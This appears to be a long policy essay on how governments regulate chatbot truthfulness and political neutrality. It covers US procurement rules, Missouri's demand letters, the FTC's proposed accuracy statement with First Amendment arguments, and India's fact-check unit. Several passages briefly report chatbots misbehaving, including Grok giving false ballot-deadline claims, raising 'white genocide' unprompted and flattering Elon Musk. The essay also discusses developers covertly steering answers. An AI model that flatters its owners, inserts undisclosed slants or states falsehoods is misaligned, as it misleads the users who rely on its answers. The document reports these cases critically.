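The principle of truth-seeking requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The principle of ideological neutrality requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into its output unless the user asks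 for them or can readily see them.

The order's account of DEI combines several meanings of bias. It includes race or sex discrimination, which is unequal treatment, and the suppression of facts about race or sex, which is a matter of accuracy. It also includes the "incorporation of concepts" such as unconscious bias, intersectionality and systemic racism, which scholars and voters argue about. A model that explained a pay gap partly by systemic racism could count as ideological under this definition. The order has no comparable list of conservative ideas.

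The examples in the order are easier to defend. One model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures of them. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but made them for other groups. The first is a factual error and the second is unequal treatment, so a rule could have prohibited either without using the word "ideological".

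The order applies only to federal purchasing, and it advises against regulating how AI models sold to private customers work. It tells the budget office to let companies satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations, and to allow exceptions for national security systems. A company that openly states its model's ideological judgments may therefore be able to sell it to the government. If an agency ends a contract because the company broke these terms and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the company pays the cost of removing the model.

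### From guidance to contract terms

The budget office's December 2025 guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI" and applies both principles mainly by requiring documents. Every company that sells a language model to an agency must supply its acceptable use policy, a summary of how the model was made and tested, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles.

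Agencies may ask for more, particularly for chatbots the public will use. They can request system prompts, the types of output that filters block, and the results of the company's bias tests. They can also ask about any changes made to comply with a foreign government's rules, which could reveal pressure that outsiders rarely see. Agencies should avoid demanding the model's weights where practicable. They had until 11 March 2026 to add the requirements to their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

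Some critics thought this was too weak. Hickok (2026) objected in *Lawfare* that the guidance lets companies evaluate themselves and barely checks existing contracts. A company that designs its own neutrality test can choose questions that its model will pass.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, then spent most of 2026 writing a standard contract clause. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares the first two drafts. The March draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to follow the principles and named DEI as a prohibited dogma. It also barred a model from refusing a request because of the company's discretionary policies. The June draft dropped the reference to DEI and the ban on such refusals, but it set a stricter standard by requiring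 contractors to "ensure" compliance.

Both drafts let the government test a model without warning, using benchmarks it need not reveal unless it relied on them to take action against the company. A contractor could therefore have to guarantee neutrality without knowing how the government would measure it. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the revised clause.

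The final version of the GSA policy is much milder. According to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively and indicate uncertainty. If the government ends a contract for cause, the company's liability for removing the model can't exceed 25 per cent of the order's value.

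However, the government has kept considerable discretion. It may test a model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". It can suspend use of the model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the company had dealt with the problem. The company must also report within seven days any change that materially increases output bias.

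The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the agency planned to add the clause to its main schedule of contracts in November. It covers chatbots, assistants and office tools in which a language model is a material feature, but not a contractor's purely internal use of AI.

*'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) collected reactions to the changes. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, thought they reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the original requirement was. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the shorter text left less opportunity for "political weaponization", though an official could still try to pressure a vendor. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, supported testing for bias but didn't know what "unsolicited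 ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could label whatever they disliked as ideological and refuse to buy it.

McSherry worries that one meaning of bias can replace another. The clause lists bias and ideological content together and defines neither for the contractor. An agency could use the same wording to reject a model that discriminates against veterans or one that mentions systemic racism.

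### Missouri and the ranking of presidents

Two weeks before Trump signed the order, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. According to his office's *Attorney General Bailey Fights To Expose Big Tech Censorship Of President Trump*, the complaint concerned chatbots' answers to the request "Rank the last five presidents from best to worst, specifically regarding antisemitism." ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini had put Trump last. Bailey said this contradicted "objective historical facts", citing Trump's decision to move the US embassy to Jerusalem and the Abraham Accords, agreements between Israel and several Arab states.

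Bailey relied on a Missouri consumer protection law against deceptive business practices. He argued that the companies advertised their chatbots as neutral and then gave customers slanted answers. In his letters, he asked whether the companies trained their systems to treat political viewpoints differently, and demanded all internal records on how they select or censor inputs. He also raised the possibility that the companies could lose safe harbour protection.

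Consumer law can properly cover false claims about a product. If a company advertised that its chatbot treated both parties' requests equally, but secretly instructed it to refuse to write leaflets for one party, customers would have reason to complain. A ranking of presidents is different because it is an opinion, and a user who asks for one can expect one president to be ranked last. In his statement, Bailey referred to "censorship targeted at our President". On that evidence, this is the clearest attempt at political control among the American cases here, since an official threatened legal action to contest an unflattering answer about the head of state.

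The legal basis was weak. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump* quotes two scholars of the First Amendment, which protects free speech from government interference. Genevieve Lakier of the University of Chicago said that an attorney general's power to enforce consumer law did not include threatening an investigation to change how chatbots rank Trump. In the relevant precedent, *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop serving the National Rifle Association, and the Supreme Court unanimously found that officials may not use such pressure to punish speech. Evelyn Douek of Stanford called the fraud theory "performatively ridiculous" but warned that companies might appease officials anyway, because the political incentives favour it.

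The letters have no reported outcome. Bailey left to become co-deputy director of the FBI in September 2025, and ProPublica reports that the next attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, intended to run the office in a different style. Its account suggests that some of Bailey's actions were meant mainly to attract attention. He had earlier used the same kind of consumer protection power to demand records from Media Matters, a group that had criticised X. A federal judge blocked that investigation as likely retaliation, and Bailey later settled without having found misconduct. It is unknown whether any of the four companies changed its chatbot's answers after the letters, and a company that did so quietly would have little reason to announce it.

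### The buyer's case and the critics' case

The best argument for the federal order is that a buyer may decide what to buy. A tax agency is responsible for what its website's chatbot tells citizens, and it has good reason to want correct answers free of party politics. No company has a right to a federal contract, and one that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers. Supporters also argue that their opponents imposed political requirements first. In the Justice Department's account, laws such as Colorado's original act already forced a worldview on developers by requiring them to prevent unequal results. Preferring equal results to identical treatment is a political choice, and people can reasonably reject it.

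The comparison is limited because anti-discrimination law governs decisions about people, who can wrongly lose a job or a loan, while the order also covers what a model says about race and sex when no such decision is involved. A state can forbid employers from rejecting applicants because they are women without taking a position on what a chatbot should say about feminism.

Critics reply that federal purchasing can reshape models sold to everyone. EFF describes the order as an attempt to "strong-arm" companies into adapting their models to the administration's ideology. Trump's remarks at the signing give this some support. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him encouraging "all American companies to join us in rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", an appeal that goes well beyond what agencies buy.

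How far the effect spreads depends on how a company complies. It can give federal customers their own system prompt and filters without changing the public version. The budget office's guidance treats such customisable instructions as a useful feature. But the final GSA clause also covers how a contractor designs and trains a model, and a change made in training would probably reach the company's other customers. The financial pressure is real, but none of these documents shows that a company has made such a change, so the effect on commercial models remains an inference.

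Constitutional law doesn't settle the argument either. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues explain that American courts treat viewpoint discrimination, in which the government favours or targets particular opinions, as the most serious kind of restriction on speech. But courts haven't decided whether a chatbot's output counts as speech. In a case against the company Character Technologies, a federal judge declined to hold at that stage that it does, but accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive information. That right may matter more for political control, because it protects users whether or not the chatbot's output counts as speech.

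### Can anyone measure political neutrality?

Officials who require neutrality need a way to recognise it, and the budget office's guidance mentions prompt pairs, in which a tester makes the same request from two political sides. The tester might ask for one leaflet supporting a tax rise and another opposing it, then check whether the model writes both and compare how persuasive they are and how many warnings it adds to each.

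Pairing a conservative request with a matching progressive one can reveal a slant. Suppose a model treats both sides alike in 180 of 200 pairs. In the other 20, it refuses only the conservative request 16 times and only the progressive one 4 times. If each side were equally likely to be refused, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance in about one in 85 such tests. The tester could fairly say that the model favours progressive requests in this set.

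However, the result depends on the set of requests. If several of the conservative requests were more insulting than the requests they were paired with, the model may have reacted to the insults. Some requests have no fair partner. For example, pairing a leaflet that says an election took place on Tuesday with one that says it took place on Wednesday tests the model's knowledge of the date rather than its political bias.

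Neutrality also has competing definitions. It could mean giving both sides equal help, staying close to the middle of public opinion, or reporting the evidence wherever it leads. A model can't always do all three. If one party is right about the unemployment figures and the other is wrong, treating their claims equally will mislead the user. The middle of public opinion shifts after an election and differs between Germany and Texas, although the same model may serve both. Executive Order 14319 calls for both truth and neutrality but doesn't specify which takes priority when they conflict. The Federal Trade Commission concedes in its accuracy proposal, as quoted by EFF, that the "exact line of what constitutes bias may be difficult to draw".

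Bias is easier to measure when the question is narrow. The Future of Free Speech used 64 prompts, and the Oversight Board requested leaflets and poems, to test whether models would help with controversial or critical material. Refusals are fairly easy to count, even if readers disagree about which prompts belong in such a test. A contract could require a company to help equally with a published set of matched requests, and both sides could check the result, but it could not sensibly require a model to be neutral about everything.

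The Missouri ranking shows how little an isolated answer can prove. If each of the four chatbots had picked its last-placed president at random, at least three would have picked Trump only about 3 times in 100, so chance is a poor explanation. But the chatbots learned from much of the same public text and could have given the same answer without any instruction from their makers. No complete ranking would be neutral either, because one of the five presidents has to come last. A chatbot could decline to rank them, or describe each president's record and leave the judgment to the user. If it did so only after an attorney general complained, its answer would look more neutral, but the official would have changed what it says about the president.

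## What "truthful" can mean: accuracy, deception and official truth

Although many statements are plainly right or wrong, a complaint that a chatbot is untruthful can mean at least six different things. A regulator can investigate only some of them without taking a political side.

### Which untruths a regulator can test

The simplest case is a factual error that can be checked. After Joe Biden withdrew from the 2024 presidential race, Grok gave users the false information that Kamala Harris had missed the ballot deadline in nine states and couldn't replace him there. It repeated this for more than a week, according to *Comments of Free Press*, a filing by a media advocacy group (Jindia, Benavidez and Wood, 2026). Anyone can look up a ballot deadline, so officials from either party should reach the same answer.

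A detail that a model has made up, such as a court judgment that never existed, is often called a hallucination. A regulator can search the court's records for the judgment.

When a company lies about its AI product, the company is responsible for the deception, regardless of how the model answers questions. In a joint filing, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) cite two cases brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law. DoNotPay had claimed that its chatbot could replace a lawyer, and Workado had misrepresented the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. The FTC could check both claims against what the products did.

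Contested judgments are matters of opinion, so no test can show whether they are true. If someone asks whether the Supreme Court should have more judges, a regulator can check the chatbot's figure for the current number, but not whether its view on adding more is correct.

A regulator can partly test for an undisclosed slant in an AI model. After one update, Grok repeatedly brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects. A regulator can find out whether a developer instructed its model to slant its answers and whether it told users. But to measure how slanted the answers are, the regulator must first decide what would count as an unslanted answer.

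Official truth is a claim treated as true in law because a state body says so, without an independent test. In an April 2025 memorandum, President Trump accused Chris Krebs, a former US cybersecurity official, of "falsely and baselessly" denying that the 2020 election was stolen. The memorandum doesn't bind chatbots, but if a regulator used it as a standard of accuracy, a chatbot would break the rules by correctly answering that Biden won. India's fact-check unit and Russia's false-information offences are attempts to write official truth into law.

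### From Executive Order 14365 to the FTC's proposal

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025 to replace differing state AI laws with a single national policy. The order directed the FTC to explain how the federal ban on deceptive business practices applies to AI models, and when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to a model's "truthful outputs". It gave Colorado's original AI Act as an example of such a law.

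The FTC (2026) responded on 1 July 2026 with a proposed policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI. Its commissioners voted 2–0 to release the proposal for public comment. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, invited people to describe "the subversion of AI systems for ideological ends".

The proposal relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". A company breaks this rule if it says, omits or does something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about a matter that could affect their choices.

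Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains how the FTC applies this test. AI companies have told the public, openly or by implication, that their systems aim to give the best answer they can, so users expect accurate answers and rely on them. A company that secretly steers its model towards an aim users didn't request and wouldn't expect may be deceiving them. The FTC's example is a developer that trains its model to distort factual answers in order to correct "historical injustices". The company can avoid liability by clearly disclosing the aim. A state law doesn't excuse an undisclosed distortion, and federal law may override a state law that requires one.

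Groups that often disagree about regulation opposed the proposal. Free Press and EFF support more transparency from AI companies, while the libertarian Cato Institute and the free-market R Street Institute want fewer state rules.

### Slogans, encyclopedias and Fox News

The FTC quotes AI companies' marketing as evidence that they promise accuracy. It cites the statement that OpenAI is "working hard to make AI systems more useful and reliable" and the description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". In *Comments of TechFreedom*, published by the technology policy think tank TechFreedom, Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026) call such lines puffery (praise too vague to prove false), which the FTC doesn't usually pursue.

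Encyclopedias have promised much more. In 1922 the Encyclopedia Americana promised accuracy and fairness without "prejudice or bias of any kind". The FTC has sued encyclopedia publishers over their sales practices, but Szóka and his co-authors say it has never policed an encyclopedia's objectivity. In 2004 FTC chairman Timothy Muris declined to investigate the Fox News slogan "Fair and Balanced" because he saw no way to do so without evaluating the news itself.

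The FTC has occasionally challenged advertising claims about a book's contents. In 1967 it acted against Rodale Press for promising that readers of a health encyclopedia would find the answer to any health problem, a claim specific enough to disprove. The Cato Institute makes a similar point about the precedents cited in the proposal, which include a company that claimed to prevent disease but had no study to support the claim, and another that charged hidden fees.

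This objection works well against slogans, but it wouldn't protect a company that advertised its chatbot as having no political instructions while its system prompt told it never to criticise the president. The FTC could prove that lie just by reading the prompt. TechFreedom accepts a comparable case, in which a chatbot recommends a product because its developer has a hidden financial interest.

Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* finds that the proposal's rhetoric reads as if the FTC plans to sue over liberal answers, but its legal analysis concerns what companies claim about their models. A final version that kept only the legal analysis would be much harder to misuse.

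### What users expect

The FTC says that more than 90 per cent of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. Szóka and colleagues trace the figure to a Forbes article about an Anthropic report. The report found that 8.7 per cent of users checked facts that mattered in their conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

Some of the other 91.3 per cent may have been busy or not very interested, some may have checked an answer elsewhere, and some may have wanted something with few facts to check, such as a birthday poem. The figure also comes from one company's users, and it doesn't measure whether they thought Claude was politically neutral.

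Public Knowledge and its co-signers note that the FTC offers no survey or complaint data on this point, although it expects companies to support their own claims with evidence. They also think the marketing quotations undermine the FTC's case. xAI sells Grok as "truth-seeking" and "unfiltered", while Anthropic sells Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure". Consumers who see these claims have some reason to suspect that the products reflect different priorities.

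The FTC could settle much of this with a survey. It could ask people what they expect from a chatbot when they raise a political subject, and whether they would switch to another if they learned that it had a hidden instruction. The second question matters because the law covers only deception that could affect a consumer's choices.

Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *Comments of the R Street Institute*, reply that people can already read published tests of chatbots' political bias, just as they read reviews of video games. These tests help users who look for them but do little for someone who has no reason to suspect a slant. A company can also change its system prompt the day after a test appears.

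### Deliberate steering and honest error

The FTC says that hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology don't in themselves violate Section 5, although a company may not mislead people about how often they occur. The proposal targets deliberate design choices, so the same wrong answer could be lawful or unlawful depending on its cause. Suppose a chatbot exaggerates the number of women at a historical conference. The FTC has no objection if the model hallucinated the figure, but it may call the answer deceptive if the developer secretly trained the model to add women to historical accounts.

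An investigator would need system prompts, training records and staff messages to establish why a model gave a particular answer. Cato asks how the FTC would distinguish a mistake from "willful manipulation", and whether a company could escape liability by calling an answer a hallucination. Purnell and Thierer object to the investigation itself. They think it would be unconstitutional for officials to compare a model's code and answers with its developer's stated ideology, because the officials would be deciding whether the developer had described its own opinions correctly.

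The proposal also tends to treat accuracy and equality as competing aims, although a deliberate change can serve both. Jindia and colleagues describe an algorithm for allocating medical funding that treated Black patients' lower spending early in an illness as a sign that they needed less care. They may have spent less because they had less money. A developer that corrected this would be deliberately steering the system towards equal treatment, and would also improve its estimates of medical need. The FTC could accept such a correction as an improvement in accuracy, but a cautious developer might not rely on that, because the proposal also warns that companies may suppress accuracy in favour of "so-called 'equity'".

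Public Knowledge and its co-signatories argue that accuracy has a clear meaning for a system that diagnoses disease from labelled examples, but not for a chatbot's behaviour as a whole. Developers have to choose how a chatbot answers, because a model that has only been through its first stage of training isn't much use for practical tasks. An investigator can check individual facts in the chatbot's answers, but has no neutral version of it to compare the rest with.

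Some steering follows government pressure. Cato describes how the Trump administration blocked Anthropic's Fable 5 model over security concerns, and the company then re-released it with stronger filters. The filters send questions on certain subjects to less capable models, so some users get a less complete answer than they wanted. Cato says this would appear to be deceptive under the FTC's reasoning. Anthropic could defend itself by showing that it had clearly told users about the filters, but the case shows that the word "steering" covers a lot of ordinary safety work.

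The FTC concedes that bias is hard to define. It says only that a company goes too far if it forces a system to put a single ideological aim above everything else. That standard describes an extreme case and gives developers little help with the milder choices they usually make.

The examples in the FTC's proposal also point in one political direction, since correcting historical injustices and promoting equity are aims associated with the left. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories contrast this with the treatment of xAI, whose chatbot Grok has lavished unrealistic praise on Elon Musk and raised "white genocide" unprompted. At the end of July 2026, they knew of no FTC investigation into either episode. Free Press doesn't want the FTC to apply the proposal to Grok, because that would raise the same constitutional objections. The examples are good evidence of which opinions concern the FTC,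 but weaker evidence of whom it would sue.

### Whether a disclosure would help

A company that wants to steer its model can disclose this to users. According to Arnold & Porter, the disclosure must be prominent and persistent enough to change what users expect, so a line buried in the terms of service may not be enough. It is unclear whether a company could simply state that its answers comply with anti-discrimination law.

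Several comments argue that this requirement would itself violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *West Virginia State Board of Education v. Barnette* (1943), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not make schoolchildren salute the flag, because no official may prescribe what is orthodox in politics or other matters of opinion.

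The government has more latitude to require commercial disclosures under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), which covers "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a product or service. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the court refused to extend this to notices about abortion. A notice that a chatbot puts ideology before accuracy would be neither purely factual nor uncontroversial. It would force developers to contradict their own beliefs, because, as Szóka and colleagues point out, they make their choices believing the answers will be better.

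Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF would rather require companies to publish facts, such as the sources of a model's training data or the text of its system prompt. They cite a 2026 study in which 89 per cent of participants supported some transparency about system prompts. Executive Order 14319, on federal purchasing, already accepts disclosure of a system prompt as one way to comply. If system prompts were published, users could judge the instructions for themselves, and no official would have to label them ideological. But a system prompt doesn't reveal a slant trained into the model's weights, so a company could hide one there.

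### Overriding state laws

The FTC accepts that its founding Act doesn't expressly override state law. It relies instead on implied pre-emption, under which federal law prevails if a company can't obey both laws or if the state law obstructs what Congress intended. A state law that ordered AI companies to deceive their customers would meet this test, but Public Knowledge and its co-signatories say the FTC hasn't identified such a law.

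Its main example is Colorado's revised AI Act. The FTC fears that developers will alter their models' output to avoid liability for their customers' discrimination. The three groups answer that a developer is liable only for uses it intended, advertised or otherwise provided for. Even a developer that altered its model could obey both laws by telling users about the change. The argument that Colorado obstructs federal law is therefore weak, though a court could accept it if disclosing such changes proved very difficult.

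A policy statement also lacks the force of law. The Federal Communications Commission adopted a statement of internet policy in 2005 and three years later used its principles in an order against Comcast, which had interfered with customers' file sharing. A federal appeals court threw out the order in 2010, explaining that policy statements "are not delegations of regulatory authority". Executive Order 14365 separately calls for legislation to override conflicting state laws, which suggests that its drafters didn't expect the FTC's statement to be enough.

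Cato and R Street share the FTC's concern about state AI laws. Purnell and Thierer count more than 1,800 pending AI-related laws, most of them in the states, and warn that a large state's rules can become national standards because companies can't build a separate version of a model for each state. They want Congress to act. Cato mentions another option, the constitutional doctrine that prevents states from unduly burdening trade with other states.

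Neither group accepts Section 5 as the remedy. Purnell and Thierer say the FTC confuses a state that imposes an ideology on developers with a developer that chooses one for itself. Cato warns that a future commission could use the same power for opposite ends, such as acting against a company whose chatbot emphasised the biological side of sex and gender. Ferguson took a narrower view of the FTC's role in 2024, when he wrote as a commissioner that Congress had not given it power "to regulate AI standing alone".

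### *Moody v. NetChoice* and the constitutional argument

TechFreedom, The Future of Free Speech, and Public Knowledge with its co-signatories rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court decision about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. Texas wanted to correct feeds it considered biased against conservatives. The Court said platforms express themselves when they select and arrange other people's posts, and that it is "no job for government" to "un-bias" private expression.

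Kazaryan (2026) applies this reasoning to AI in *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission*, written for The Future of Free Speech. On this view, developers exercise editorial discretion when they choose training materials, shape a model's behaviour and decide what it may produce. If that is right, the FTC is trying to control the editorial choices of chatbot developers, as Texas tried to control those of social media platforms.

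The FTC would probably answer that it regulates misleading advertising, which the First Amendment doesn't protect. TechFreedom replies that the agency can't judge whether a claim of objectivity is misleading without deciding what counts as objective. This is convincing when the claim is a promise to be "truth-seeking", since someone would have to decide what the truth is, but not when it is a false statement that a chatbot has no political instructions.

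*Moody* doesn't settle the matter for chatbots. The court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't considered everything the laws covered, and it left aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice when it hands moderation to an AI tool. A chatbot's words are even further from a human decision, because nobody at the company picks them. The FTC still faces a difficulty, because it excuses accidents and targets deliberate steering, which has a stronger claim to be the developer's own speech.

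In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The decision supports the view that the government can't compel balance. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the court overturned a law against lying about military medals and found no general exception to free speech for false statements. Fraud remains punishable, so *Alvarez* wouldn't protect a company that lied to customers for money.

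In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), activists in New York sued the Chinese search engine Baidu for leaving their pro-democracy writing out of its results. A federal district court ruled against them, treating the results as editorial judgments. So the principle that would stop the FTC from dictating a chatbot's politics can also protect a company whose choices happen to suit a foreign government.

The proposal could affect speech even if the FTC never won a case. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had no power to ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Distributors withdrew the books, and the Supreme Court ruled that the scheme was unconstitutional censorship. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories fear a similar result, since an FTC investigation is expensive even for a company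 that would win in court.

### A proposal that is not yet final

At the end of August 2026, the Federal Register still listed the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) as a proposal with no effective date. The comment period had closed on 31 July. *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a briefing by the law firm BCLP, describes policy statements as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. To punish a company, the FTC would have to bring a case under Section 5, which it could do whether or not it finalises the statement. The agency's 2026 inquiry into AI safety incidents is separate and does not enforce this proposal.

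The FTC has already made a similar argument outside AI. According to the Cato Institute, the agency warned Apple News in February 2026 that the service's selection of news could deceive users. The warning was not a ruling, but it shows that the FTC is willing to treat editorial choices as possible consumer deception.

A case about vaccines would most clearly show how the FTC could end up enforcing official truth. After reviewing 31 studies and five meta-analyses, a World Health Organization committee concluded that the best evidence shows vaccines do not cause autism. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now says that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is "not an evidence-based claim". If a developer trained its chatbot to follow the WHO committee, the chatbot's answers would be correct on the evidence. An FTC that deferred to the CDC could still call them a distortion.

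## Misinformation and election integrity: India's rules

In 2023, India's government gave itself the power to decide which online claims about its own work were false. This was more direct than if the FTC deferred to the CDC on vaccines and so enforced another agency's view of a scientific question. The courts stopped India's plan, but officials still have most of their other ways to remove posts and put pressure on AI companies.

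Misinformation is false or misleading information that people spread without meaning to deceive anyone, while disinformation is false information that they spread in order to deceive. A voter who passes on the wrong polling date in good faith spreads misinformation, but a party worker who invented the date to keep opponents from voting spreads disinformation. Officials often use "misinformation" for both, because it is easier to see that a date is wrong than to prove why someone posted it.

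Synthetic media are images, sound or video generated or altered with a computer, now usually with AI. A deepfake is a realistic piece of synthetic media that shows a person saying or doing something they never did. Not all synthetic media mislead people, and plenty of misinformation involves no AI. During the 2013 riots in Muzaffarnagar, a district in northern India, people shared an old video from abroad as footage of a local killing. A ban on deepfakes would not have covered it, because the video was real and only the description was false.

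### How safe harbour gives officials influence

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act of 2000 gives intermediaries safe harbour. Under the IT Rules of 2021, a platform keeps this protection only if it tells users what they may not post, deals with complaints within fixed times, and removes unlawful content when a court or an authorised official tells it to.

Under Rule 7, a platform that breaks these rules can lose its safe harbour. Prosecutors and private claimants can then try to hold the company responsible for what its users post. A platform with hundreds of millions of users can't check every post in advance, so it has a strong reason to obey even orders against posts it thinks are lawful.

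The government can demand a removal in two ways. The first is Section 69A of the Act, which lets it block content on listed grounds, such as national security and public order. Human Rights Watch (2026), an international rights group, describes the safeguards in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), a Supreme Court case about online speech: a senior official must give written reasons, the government must let the affected user respond if it can identify them, and a committee must review the order.

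Section 79(3)(b) sets out no such procedure. It withdraws safe harbour from a platform that knows about unlawful content and fails to remove it quickly. In the same case, the court held that a platform has this knowledge only once it receives a court order or a government notification.

The constitution also limits what officials may suppress. Article 19(2) lists the permitted reasons for restricting speech, including public order, defamation and incitement to an offence, and the Supreme Court has ruled that the list is complete. Like the list in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it doesn't include falsehood.

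### The fact-check unit of 2023

The government first amended the rules in October 2022, creating committees to hear users' appeals against platforms' moderation decisions. It amended them again on 6 April 2023. According to Supreme Court Observer's *SC issues notice in Union’s appeal on IT Rules 2023*, this amendment required platforms to make reasonable efforts not to host information about the "business of the Central Government" that a fact-check unit set up by that government had identified as "fake, false or misleading".

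Suppose someone posts that the government has closed 40 hospitals. The health ministry replies that it merged them with larger ones, though many patients would call that a closure. The government's fact-check unit then marks the post as misleading, so the government decides whether criticism of itself is true. The platform must take down the post or risk losing its safe harbour.

The rule also had a more defensible use. A fake notice promising every pensioner 5,000 rupees could lead people to give a fraudster their bank details, and the pensions ministry knows better than anyone whether it issued the notice. But the government could already publish a denial, without making platforms remove anything, through the fact-checking service its Press Information Bureau had run since 2019.

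Kunal Kamra, a comedian and political satirist, challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court four days after the government issued it. The Editors Guild of India and the Association of Indian Magazines later brought their own cases. According to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to the IT Rules 2023*, Kamra argued that the vague wording would make people censor themselves and that the government would be "the Judge and the Prosecutor". The government called the challenge premature. It said that the unit would rely on evidence and that anyone whose post was taken down could go to court.

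The two judges disagreed when they ruled on 31 January 2024. Justice Gautam Patel wanted to strike down the amendment. He thought "misleading" was entirely subjective, and that platforms would remove doubtful posts for fear of losing their safe harbour. In his view, the government would then have the final say on what was false and on "the right to place an opposing point of view".

Justice Neela Gokhale would have upheld the rule. She read it as covering only patently untrue information, not satire, opinion or political criticism. In her view, a platform would lose safe harbour only if it kept up content that the constitution allows the state to restrict, and a court would make the final decision. She also thought it unfair to assume that the unit would be biased because the government had appointed it.

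Gokhale's reading would protect users if platforms were willing to defend users' posts in court. However, removing too many posts is usually cheaper for a platform than a court case. The user could still sue, but a ruling months later would do little for someone whose post about hospitals had disappeared a week before an election.

A third judge, A. S. Chandurkar, had to break the tie. He first let the government set up the unit while he considered the case, because a later ruling against the amendment would also undo the unit's work. The government set it up on 20 March 2024, and the Supreme Court suspended it the next day. The Quint's *Supreme Court Puts Govt Fact-Checking Unit Notified Under IT Rules on Hold* notes that the unit was part of the Press Information Bureau and that a general election was approaching.

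At that hearing, lawyers opposing the unit objected to relying on the government's promise to spare satire and political commentary. One complained that the Bombay court had relied "on the assumption that the government will be good boys", according to Supreme Court Observer's *Supreme Court stays Union government’s notification establishing a fact check unit*. Another pointed out that under *Shreya Singhal*, a promise to apply an unconstitutional law fairly doesn't make the law constitutional.

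On 20 September 2024, Chandurkar agreed with Patel that the amendment was unconstitutional. He found its key words vague and its restrictions wider than Article 19(2) allows. He also held that the amendment went beyond the powers granted by the IT Act, and that the state has no duty to ensure that citizens receive only information it considers true. He saw no good reason to police claims about the government online when the same claims could appear in print.

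The government's appeal is still before the Supreme Court. Free Press Journal's *SC To Examine Centre's Appeal* reports that the court excused a 400-day delay in filing it. On 10 March 2026 the court refused to suspend the Bombay ruling, so the unit can't operate in the meantime. Chief Justice Surya Kant said that online misinformation could be dangerous and affect public institutions, but that any regulation would need clearly defined safeguards. The court also said it would set out principles for curbing misinformation, so the final ruling could affect more than this unit.

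### Gemini's answer about Narendra Modi

In February 2024, a user asked Google's chatbot Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that Modi had been accused of policies that some experts characterised as fascist. Screenshots showed that it gave more guarded answers to the same question about Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky.

Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister, wrote on X that the answer violated the IT Rules and several provisions of the criminal code. Google said it had worked quickly to address the issue and that Gemini could be unreliable on current events and politics.

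The comparison between leaders raised a fair question about unequal treatment, which anyone could have tested by asking the same question about each leader. Chandrasekhar's legal claim was much weaker, because the provision he cited, Rule 3(1)(b), concerns material that users post, and Google's model had written this text. The answer also reported an opinion that some experts hold, so it was not plainly false. As in Missouri, an official invoked the law against an unflattering answer about the country's leader.

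On 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) sent an advisory telling platforms to ensure that their systems, including large language models, did not permit "any bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of the electoral process". Companies also needed the "explicit permission of the Government of India" before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" models to the public. They had 15 days to report what they had done.

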